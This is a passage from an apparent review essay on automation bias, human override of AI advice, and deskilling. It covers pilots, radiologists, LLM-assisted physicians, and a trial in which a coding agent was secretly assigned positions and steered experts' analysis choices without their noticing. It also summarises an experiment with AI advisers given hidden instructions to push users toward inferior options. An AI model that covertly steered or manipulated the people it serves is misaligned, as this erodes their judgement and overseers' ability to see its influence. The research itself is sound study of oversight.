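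Finally, people may feel that the machine has taken over part of the responsibility. Psychologists call the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone "social loafing", and Skitka and colleagues suspected that a computer could take the place of the other group members. After the flights, students rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. Higher ratings went with more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Because the ratings came after the task, some students may have been describing what they had done more than explaining why. The aviation researchers also suggested that people treat the computer as an authority. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may also play a part, since a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that the computer has information they missed.

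### What expertise changes

The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) was the best-known test of medical expertise before the recent trials with language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

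| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but only the most experienced group gained much from it, and even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups performed almost the same, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would hardly be able to tell its most experienced radiologists from its least experienced.

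The same column shows that radiologists departed from a correct suggestion about one time in five (a false override). So people sometimes reject the machine's good advice as well as accepting its bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* shows a similar mixture across the wider literature. Ten of its 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, while others reported clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the AI at all.

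*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI in the mammogram study was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they think is from an AI, not how they would perform with a particular product. Three in ten suggestions were also wrong, which is a high error rate, and a radiologist who met it for months might well stop trusting the tool.

Expertise protects people against some kinds of error more than others. Among airline pilots, greater experience has even been associated with more errors of omission. Knowing what an engine fire looks like helps a pilot judge an alert, but it does not help them notice that an alert is missing if they are not looking at the instruments.

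### What training changes

The crew experiment also tested three kinds of instruction. The researchers told one group of students that they could verify the aid's directives and a second group that they must. They told a third group to verify every directive and also taught it about errors of omission and commission, why people make them and how to prevent them. Skitka reports that, out of six wrong directives, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives.

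None of the instructions reduced omissions, which fits the attention account. Each directive from the aid reminds a student who has learned to distrust directives to check the gauges, but there is no reminder when the aid misses a problem. To catch those problems, the student would have to scan the gauges constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over.

Doctors who use language models have a similar problem, made harder because the wrong answer may be a fluent paragraph of reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, to see whether AI-trained doctors would be misled. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output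 critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases for 22 of the physicians, while the other 22 were offered recommendations with no planted errors. Because the researchers chose the errors themselves, it matters less that newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4o.

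The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning, described in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). Physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for each part. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

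| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The raw gap in reasoning scores was 11.6 percentage points. The trial's headline figure was larger, at 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), because it was adjusted using a statistical model. For the top diagnosis, the raw gap was 14.4 points and the adjusted gap was 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6).

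These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a single case, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the raw drop on the flawed ones was about 23 points. Consulting the AI was also optional, and only about 70 per cent of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from accepting wrong answers. It can't show whether or how much the training helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison. Some of the same researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

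### Is it the machine, or just the wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial does not isolate automation bias, because it compares physicians who received correct information with those who received some wrong information. Wrong information from a senior colleague or a textbook might have lowered their scores just as much. Both groups had an AI, so the trial does not show what the AI itself contributed.

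They are right about this. To separate the two explanations, the trial would need physicians who received the same recommendations, right and wrong, with the same wording but from a human source. Researchers could then calculate the part of the effect that is specific to AI:

AI-specific effect = (score with correct AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with correct human advice − score with wrong human advice)

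A result close to zero would mean that wrong advice misleads physicians equally whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. A positive result would mean that they defer more to the machine, and a negative one that colleagues mislead them more easily. Adding a group with no advice would show whether physicians given a wrong recommendation do worse than they would alone. The original trial can't show that either, nor can the mammogram study to the extent that it compares wrong suggestions with right ones.

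The objection is much weaker against Skitka's omission result. The aid failed to announce those six events but gave no false information about them, and the unaided students had no announcements either. The unaided students caught 97 per cent of the events and the students with the aid caught 59 per cent, so something about having the aid made people stop looking.

Whether people defer to machines in particular or to any confident and plausible advice has limited practical importance for the person in charge of an AI system. A misdiagnosed patient is no better off because the doctor would have accepted the same bad advice from a colleague. The distinction matters more to whoever has to choose a remedy. In the first case, it might help to change how people think about machines. In the second, the remedy has to give them a reason and an opportunity to look at the evidence for themselves.

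### When the evidence arrives and doesn't help

The physicians in that trial diagnosed cases without learning whether they were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people who see the results of their decisions discover that the machine is wrong. They ran two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

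| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

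In both experiments, the physicians followed the AI's labels when choosing whom to treat and rated the drug as more effective for the patients the AI favoured. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. At the programmed recovery rates, that meant six or seven fewer recoveries.

The physicians' rating of 51 for those patients was close to the right answer of 50, but in the second experiment they gave almost the same rating to a drug that did nothing. With both drugs, 70 per cent of treated patients recovered. The physicians may have paid attention mainly to the people they had treated and neglected the comparison with those they hadn't.

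The labels also affected what evidence the physicians saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 "high sensitivity" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and only 11 "low sensitivity" patients, of whom about 8 recovered. The recovery rates were equal, but a physician who counted only successes would have concluded that the AI was right. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who treated more "low sensitivity" patients also rated the drug more highly for them, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

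The AI did only analysis, and the physician chose every treatment. Keeping people involved in choosing, as Onnasch and colleagues advised, did not protect them here, because they based their choices on the machine's categories.

In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability made a measurable difference. So someone who says they are sceptical of AI may be no better at noticing when it is wrong.

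*Doctors vs. Algorithms* also offers a more charitable reading. Physicians normally work with tested classification systems and have good reason not to abandon them after a few surprising cases. Here they knew nothing about the disease, the drug or the AI, so deferring to the system may have been sensible. This is a fair defence of the early decisions, but it is harder to apply to the final ratings, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes and only had to report how well the drug worked. The task was also very artificial, and the participants were survey-platform users who said they were doctors.

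The experiments had no group that received the labels from a human source, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here as well. Vinas and colleagues had run an earlier version in 2025 with members of the public, who made the same mistakes even though the labels weren't presented as the work of an AI. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but it suggests that the physicians might have trusted any official-looking label about as much.

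## Do people still decide when the AI works beside them as a teammate?

A pilot can check an engine-fire alert against other instruments, but an analyst choosing how to measure the success of a farm programme has nothing comparable to check, because competent people would choose differently depending on their experience and values. Agents now do much of the coding and arithmetic in this kind of analysis, which leaves people with more of these judgement calls. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

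The usual methods can't test that assumption because they count how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, which requires a known right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) avoided this problem by randomizing what the agent recommended. If analysts make up their own minds, this randomization, which they don't know about, should have no effect on what they choose.

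### A coin flip behind the advice

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had, each spent about an hour on one analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate the effect of an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative had subsidised and its farms could choose to join, then recommend either rolling it out to every farm or discontinuing it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent before it would roll the service out.

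In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) lists the five decisions each participant faced. The right-hand column below shows what depends on each.

| Decision | Options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Whether a farm that harvests more by spending more counts as a success |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | Whether to compare how much the two groups of farms changed, or where they stand after allowing for known differences |
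| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Whether the answer describes the farms that chose to join or everyone a rollout would reach |
| Weighting | Per farm, or by production | Whether a small farm counts as much as a large one |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | What happens to the service |

An analyst can defend either option in every row, but the choice may still decide the outcome. Suppose the advice raised yield per hectare by 5 per cent and operating costs by 3 per cent. Yield per unit of cost would then rise by only about 2 per cent. The gain in yield per hectare would meet the board's threshold, but the gain in yield per unit of cost would not.

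In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip set which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side.

### What the coin decided

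On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's assigned option 86 per cent of the time. If they had ignored it, they would have matched it about half the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues measured the agent's influence as

effect = P(chooses A | agent favours A) − P(chooses A | agent favours B)

which is 0 if the agent makes no difference and 1 if everyone always follows it. The result was 0.72. The two figures fit together, because someone who follows the agent 86 per cent of the time picks option A in 86 per cent of cases when the agent favours A and in 14 per cent when it favours B.

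Assuming nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the 0.72 means that the coin determined about 72 per cent of these decisions. The analysts would have made the other 28 per cent the same way whatever the agent favoured, and about half of those matched the agent's choice by chance.

The researchers registered four estimates in their analysis plan:

| What they estimated | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
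|---|---|---|
| Choice of option on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

Among participants who had already taken a side, 60 per cent switched when the agent argued for the other option. This was 53 points more than when the agent agreed with them, which implies that only about 7 per cent switched then. These figures probably rest on a minority of the decisions, because in 77 per cent of all decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Cornelißen reports that the researchers suspect many participants had no opinion yet at that point, and compares the result to anchoring, the tendency of the first figure or proposal to pull later judgements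 towards it.

The direct effect on the final recommendation, which the cooperative would act on, was much smaller and statistically uncertain. But in an exploratory analysis, the four preferences assigned by coin flip for the earlier decisions predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right in 61 per cent of cases, so knowing the coin flips correctly predicted about ten more of the fifty. The analysts' earlier choices of measure and method had already determined much of what they recommended.

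This kind of influence is more worrying than direct pressure on the conclusion, because a careful analyst, or a manager reading the report, is likely to focus on the recommendation and check whether the estimate supports it. In most of these reports, the estimate presumably did support it. The prediction was exploratory, so the exact figure needs to be replicated with other people and another task.

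Anthropic found a similar division of labour in data on Claude Code use, with people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. How to build software may be a technical detail that tests can check, but in the farm analysis, deciding how to do the work included choosing what counted as success.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident as everyone else. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

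The 15 per cent does not necessarily mean that participants were hiding anything or deceiving themselves. Someone asked to justify a method gives reasons for it, and an analyst who had learned the same reasons from a textbook might not mention the textbook. Either way, the person who receives the report sees justifications that sound like an expert's reasoning and give no sign of where the choices came from. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

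People also fail to acknowledge influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

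People also do not reliably notice when an adviser works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These misaligned advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on financial decisions and up to 20 on emotional ones. Even so, in the financial scenarios, 87 per cent of participants called one kind of misaligned adviser helpful, and 79 per cent said the same of another that also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser.

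### Persuasion or deference?

An analyst who weighs a good argument and agrees with it has used their own judgement and kept their authority. Deference means adopting the answer without judging the matter for oneself. The 86 per cent could include many cases of either.

Some of the evidence suggests that the agent persuaded people. Most participants could repeat its reasons, which were honest and supported options that a competent analyst could choose. Other evidence suggests that people were deferring to the agent. In 39 per cent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why an expert might prefer the other option, so even participants who were persuaded had usually heard the case for only one. If the coin had landed the other way, many of them would apparently have found the opposite argument just as convincing.

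Participants may also have been indifferent. If two methods are both respectable, it can be sensible to let the agent pick one, as a busy manager might let a colleague choose the layout of a slide. But these choices mattered much more than a layout, and someone who accepted four of them as harmless could end up with a recommendation that depended on them.

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along, and their data can't settle it, mainly because the agent gave its preference and its arguments together. A follow-up trial could separate them by giving some analysts only the agent's preference, some only the arguments, some both, and some neither. If a bare preference moved people almost as much as a preference with arguments, most of the effect would be deference. The researchers could also bring the analysts back a week later to analyse a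 similar dataset alone. Those who had been persuaded should be more likely to make the same choice again than those who had only gone along.

The answer matters for override because someone who weighs the AI's arguments might reject a bad one, whereas someone who goes along would let it through. The trial couldn't test this, because both options were always defensible. The doctors who accepted planted errors from a language model give some reason to doubt that people weigh a fluent argument very carefully.

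### How far the result goes

The agent in this trial was instructed to argue hard for its side, perhaps harder than an ordinary agent would, so the 86 per cent is not an estimate of how often analysts follow an agent in everyday work. Ordinary agents do favour some options, though. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

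A single analyst would never see the problem that consistency creates. If ten analysts use the same agent and adopt its usual choices, their agreement looks like confirmation. Had they worked separately and disagreed about the method, their client would have learned that the result depends on judgement. According to IT之家, the researchers warn about this kind of false consensus and think it could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

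The study used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject matter, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. They had little of the private knowledge that often justifies an override. An analyst who had worked with the cooperative for a decade might know that its members care far more about costs than yields, and might be harder to sway.

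The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants, a third of the sample, had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because they like the result, and it does this less well when it happens so late. This hardly threatens the main finding, because no plausible choice of analysis would create a 72-point effect from nothing. It matters more for results near the significance threshold, such as the effect on the final recommendation.

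IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The results of a smaller study are more encouraging. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals thinking aloud as they used an agent to complete a data-science hiring assessment from a large US company. People who handed more to the agent got further through the assessment, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts tended to break the work into parts and scrutinise what the agent produced, and finished less as a result.

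The two findings are compatible. An expert who scrutinises output can catch an invalid solution, but the same scrutiny would find no error in a choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. To examine that choice, an analyst has to ask what else they could reasonably have done.

The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55 per cent of analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it. Analyses took a median of 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If the agent caused even half of the difference in quality, a cooperative would be foolish to ban it to protect its analysts' independence.

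However, the trial used coin flips to decide which option an agent favoured, not who worked with AI. All 50 participants had an agent, and the people who worked alone may have differed from them in skill or motivation. None of the four registered estimates concerns the rate of flaws. The evidence that the agent influenced judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced mistakes, although differences between the groups are unlikely to explain all of a gap as wide as 55 to 6.

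### What does the teammate role add?

The trial doesn't show that people deferred because the agent was a teammate. Every participant worked with the same kind of agent, so no group received the same advice from a more passive tool. Older robot experiments are more relevant to the question of role, because the robots in them either guided people or told them what to do.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes an experiment in which a robot first guided each participant to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. When the participants came out, the robot directed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the door they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it fail. In smaller follow-up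 tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the way they had entered.

Earlier experiments in virtual environments had suggested that people would stop trusting a robot that made mistakes. Robinette suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. Alternatively, the volunteers may have thought that a robot that was bad at finding a meeting room could still know where the emergency exits were, or assumed that nobody at a university would send them into real danger. An illuminated sign in the same place might have had much the same effect. The experiment shows that people do not always reconsider an instruction after one recent failure, at least when they have little time and the machine appears to have been built for the situation.

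People also hand authority to machines deliberately. Matthew Gombolay and colleagues at MIT, in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (2015), had teams of people and a robot divide up fetching and assembly jobs. Either the participant assigned all the jobs, the participant chose their own and the robot assigned the rest, or the robot assigned everything. The robot was better than people at assigning work, and participants preferred to give it control. They still valued human teammates more than robotic ones. When people assigned the work, they were more likely to give themselves a disproportionate share if one of their teammates was a robot.

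The participants' preference makes sense because the robot produced faster schedules, the time a schedule takes is easy to measure, and everyone could see who was in charge of assigning the jobs. The robot gained both formal and real authority. The causal-inference practitioners, by contrast, kept formal authority over the farm analysis, and about half of them thought the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's, although a coin had settled most of the choices behind it. The MIT result supports letting a machine coordinate routine work, but it offers little evidence about choices where people disagree about the goal.

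A machine's share of control can also change over time. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* reports an experiment with AI teammates that controlled more or less of a team's shared resources. People's performance could stop improving when an AI teammate's influence grew, and could improve more when it shrank. Highly influential AI teammates also made the work feel more mentally demanding.

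None of this consistently affected whether people accepted the AI. Acceptance depended on whether the AI used its influence over resources in ways that served a person's own goals. A team can therefore be content with an AI that is holding back its members' performance, and a company that monitored its AI teammates with satisfaction surveys could miss the problem.

### Who gets the blame

Four experiments with 1,801 people suggest that observers hold a decision-maker more responsible for mistakes made when working with an AI than when working with another human. Participants read about lending mistakes, including discriminatory rejections, irresponsible loans and minor filing errors. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the human decision-maker's responsibility an average of 10 points higher when that person had worked with an AI.

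The difference appeared for both serious and minor mistakes. It also held when participants judged their own responsibility, even though they might have been expected to blame the machine. The likely explanation is that people see an AI as following instructions with little freedom of its own, so they assume the human made the real choices.

That assumption would have been wrong about most of the choices in the farm analysis. If an agent had steered the analyst's choice of measure, method and weighting, people would probably blame the analyst more for a bad recommendation than if a human colleague had done the steering. These judgements came from people reading scenarios, and courts and employers may reason differently. Still, working with an AI could leave a person with less real authority while others hold them more responsible for the result.

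In these experiments, responsibility fell on the person, which also complicates the common worry that neither person nor machine will be responsible when they work as teammates. But the person may not feel fully responsible while doing the work. Skitka's students felt that their computer aid had taken over some of their responsibility for the gauges.

### People who rely on the AI too little

Some teams defer much less. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a competitive question-answering game in which 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. Players could delegate a question to an AI without seeing its answer (387 decisions), or look at its suggestion and decide whether to adopt it (1,440 decisions).

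The combined teams beat both the humans and the AI agents working alone. Players failed to accept correct AI suggestions in 3.7 per cent of opportunities and followed misleading ones in 1.5 per cent. Both rates are low, and players more often relied on the AI too little than too much. Expert quiz players are probably better than most people at knowing when they know something. They also compete on questions with definite answers, which gives them a strong reason to get these decisions right.

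Players did much worse when an AI suggestion agreed with their initial wrong answer. Gor and colleagues report that under-reliance rose to 60.7 per cent in this situation. It seems that players who had found support for their mistake then rejected the correct answer when it was available, so whether they relied on AI depended on whether it agreed with them. When a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for telling who was right.

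In the farm trial, by contrast, people with a position often abandoned it when the agent disagreed. The type of question most likely explains the difference. A quiz player may feel sure of a fact, but an analyst choosing between two defensible methods has less reason to be sure of either.

Doctors can also give an AI less weight than it deserves. *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment by DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated the risk that a patient had a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis convinced them less than an equivalent but more familiar rapid test did.

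So it would be a mistake to design every AI teammate on the assumption that people will follow it. Making a hospital's AI less persuasive may keep some doctors from accepting a wrong diagnosis, but it may also harm patients whose doctors were already inclined to ignore a correct one.

### Teammate or tool?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks "teammate" is the wrong way to think of AI. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers should build powerful tools that people control, partly because only people can bear responsibility. He also warns that designers who try to imitate a human colleague may neglect what computers do unusually well, such as searching huge databases, using sensors that outperform human senses, and showing a great deal of information at once.

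Shneiderman also rejects the idea behind the ten-level scale of automation, that a machine can do more only if the person controls less. He treats human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions, both of which can be high. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the subject, frames it, decides when to press the button and can change the settings. Shneiderman wants AI systems to work in a similar way. He makes exceptions for devices such as airbags, which have to act before a person could.

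The National Academies committee argues for teaming because people and AI systems depend on each other. The division of work between them can change during a task, especially when something unexpected happens. Each then needs to keep track of what the other is doing, what information it has and when it is about to hand over work. The committee calls for research on these needs and on "other necessary teaming behaviors", which designers could easily overlook if they think only of a tool and its user. On this view, the person remains in charge of the AI. Teammates don't have to be equals, since human teams also include people with different roles and amounts of authority.

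Although one side speaks of tools and the other of teammates, both want people to understand what the machine is doing and to be able to direct it. They differ most over who takes the initiative. With a tool in Shneiderman's sense, the user decides what happens next, while a teammate may offer a view without being asked or take over work when its partner is struggling.

Research on changing the level of automation during a task bears on that difference. In adaptive automation, the system decides when to take on more or less of the work, while in adaptable automation the person decides. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 review by Calhoun, which found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance and lower workload, and that people preferred it, although there were few studies. These findings favour Shneiderman's view, but the committee also notes that operators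 may become too busy to make the change themselves when they most need help.

Designers sometimes accept machine initiative anyway, as with a US Air Force system that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into the ground. The committee reports that the system has saved several lives, but it may also make pilots more complacent. Shneiderman could reasonably class it with the airbag, since the right action is clear and a person has no time to take it.

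The farm trial is the best recent evidence for his side of the argument. The agent usually offered its opinion before the analyst had formed one, as a colleague might, and the analyst usually adopted it. But a tool can have the same effect without taking any initiative. Many users of statistical software, for example, keep the default settings. An agent that waited for a question and then argued for one side might influence people nearly as much. Hearing the case for the alternative seems to matter most, and designers could arrange for that whether they call the AI a tool or a teammate.

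Calling an AI a "teammate" may have effects of its own, but use of the term has outpaced the evidence about it, as *What's in a Name?* (2026) observes. Its experiment examines how presenting an AI as a teammate, a support or a tool affects the agency and conscious experience people attribute to it, and through these their acceptance of it. Acceptance matters, particularly to a company whose staff refuse to use a good system, but it is a poor measure of authority, since people can accept an AI and still overrule it, or accept it and stop thinking for themselves. An experiment that varied the label and the agent's behaviour separately, and counted how often people overruled good and bad advice, would do more to settle the dispute.

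## Does relying on the machine wear away the skill that overriding needs?

Counting how often people now overrule good and bad advice doesn't show whether they will still be able to tell the two apart after years of working with an AI. Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade from disuse, and many researchers now worry that the same will happen to doctors and programmers.

Suppose a radiologist who has worked from AI drafts for two years reads an X-ray without one and misses a fracture. Their skill at finding fractures may have faded from lack of practice, or, if they trained with the software, they may never have learned it. They may also still have the skill but have looked less carefully because they were used to the software marking the spot. Practice can restore a faded skill and teaching can supply a missing one, but neither helps much with inattention.

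A person may miss a fracture because a skill has faded, because they never learned it, or because their attention lapsed, and a lower test score could have any of the same causes. The studies of pilots mainly examine fading skills, while the experiments with programmers mainly examine skills that people never learned. The best-known medical study has "deskilling" in its title, but it may have measured a lapse of attention.

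### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Researchers first studied forgetting in pilots who had stopped flying altogether. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

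Airline pilots fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had practised hand-flying extensively in training. Eleven still sometimes switched off the autopilot but kept the flight director on, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two ever practised without either. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them.

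Their hand-flying had held up fairly well. During arrivals, Casner and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between flying by hand and flying on autopilot. They tested the later phases of flight only by hand, and speed errors became common in one of the two hand-flown conditions when pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away. Navigation without the computer went much worse:

| Task | Pilots making a significant error, of 16 |
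|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the approach | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. The first two rows suggest that the pilots remembered how to work the equipment. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer usually does for them.

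Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator failed, 15 pilots noticed a problem but only 9 diagnosed it. Most of these pilots therefore noticed the problem, which is the first condition for an effective override, but many did not meet the second, which is to reach a more accurate judgment than the instrument provides. Pilots who said they practised such faults in training did no better, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

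The study did not measure loss of skill, because nobody had tested these 16 pilots years earlier and there was no comparison group that had kept navigating by beacon. The pilots' recollection of thorough training and the resemblance to the 1971 results are still reasonable evidence that the skill faded.

An experimenter also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was available and 5 per cent when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who daydream lose them. But pilots who daydream on ordinary flights may also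 daydream in a simulator and make mistakes there with their skills intact, and a sample of 16 is too small to separate the two explanations.

Other researchers have found more wear in hand-flying itself. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) gave pilots a demanding manual task that included an instrument approach and an abandoned landing. Ebbatson recorded how closely they held their path and speed, and also analysed the frequency of their control movements, which shows differences in technique that the flight path can hide. An examiner judged a significant proportion of the pilots poor. Performance depended more on how much they had flown by hand recently than on their manual experience over a whole career, and the effect appeared in their control of airspeed. Ebbatson and colleagues published related results in a 2010 journal paper.

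Later studies had similar results. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) had 57 Airbus pilots with contrasting amounts of practice and training fly a 45-minute approach and landing, and found that practice and training made a significant difference to their performance. In *Flying the Needles*, long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew less precisely by hand. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total flying experience.

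These results conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots, 300 feet or the full width of the course indicator, and a pilot can get noticeably rusty before reaching those limits. None of the researchers assigned pilots to practise or not, so pilots who choose to fly by hand may already be better at it. Still, several studies found that recent practice mattered more than long experience, as one would expect if the skill fades.

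### Did Polish endoscopists lose a skill?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to colonoscopies done without the software after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on or off. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

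| | Three months before AI | Three months after, AI off | Three months after, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

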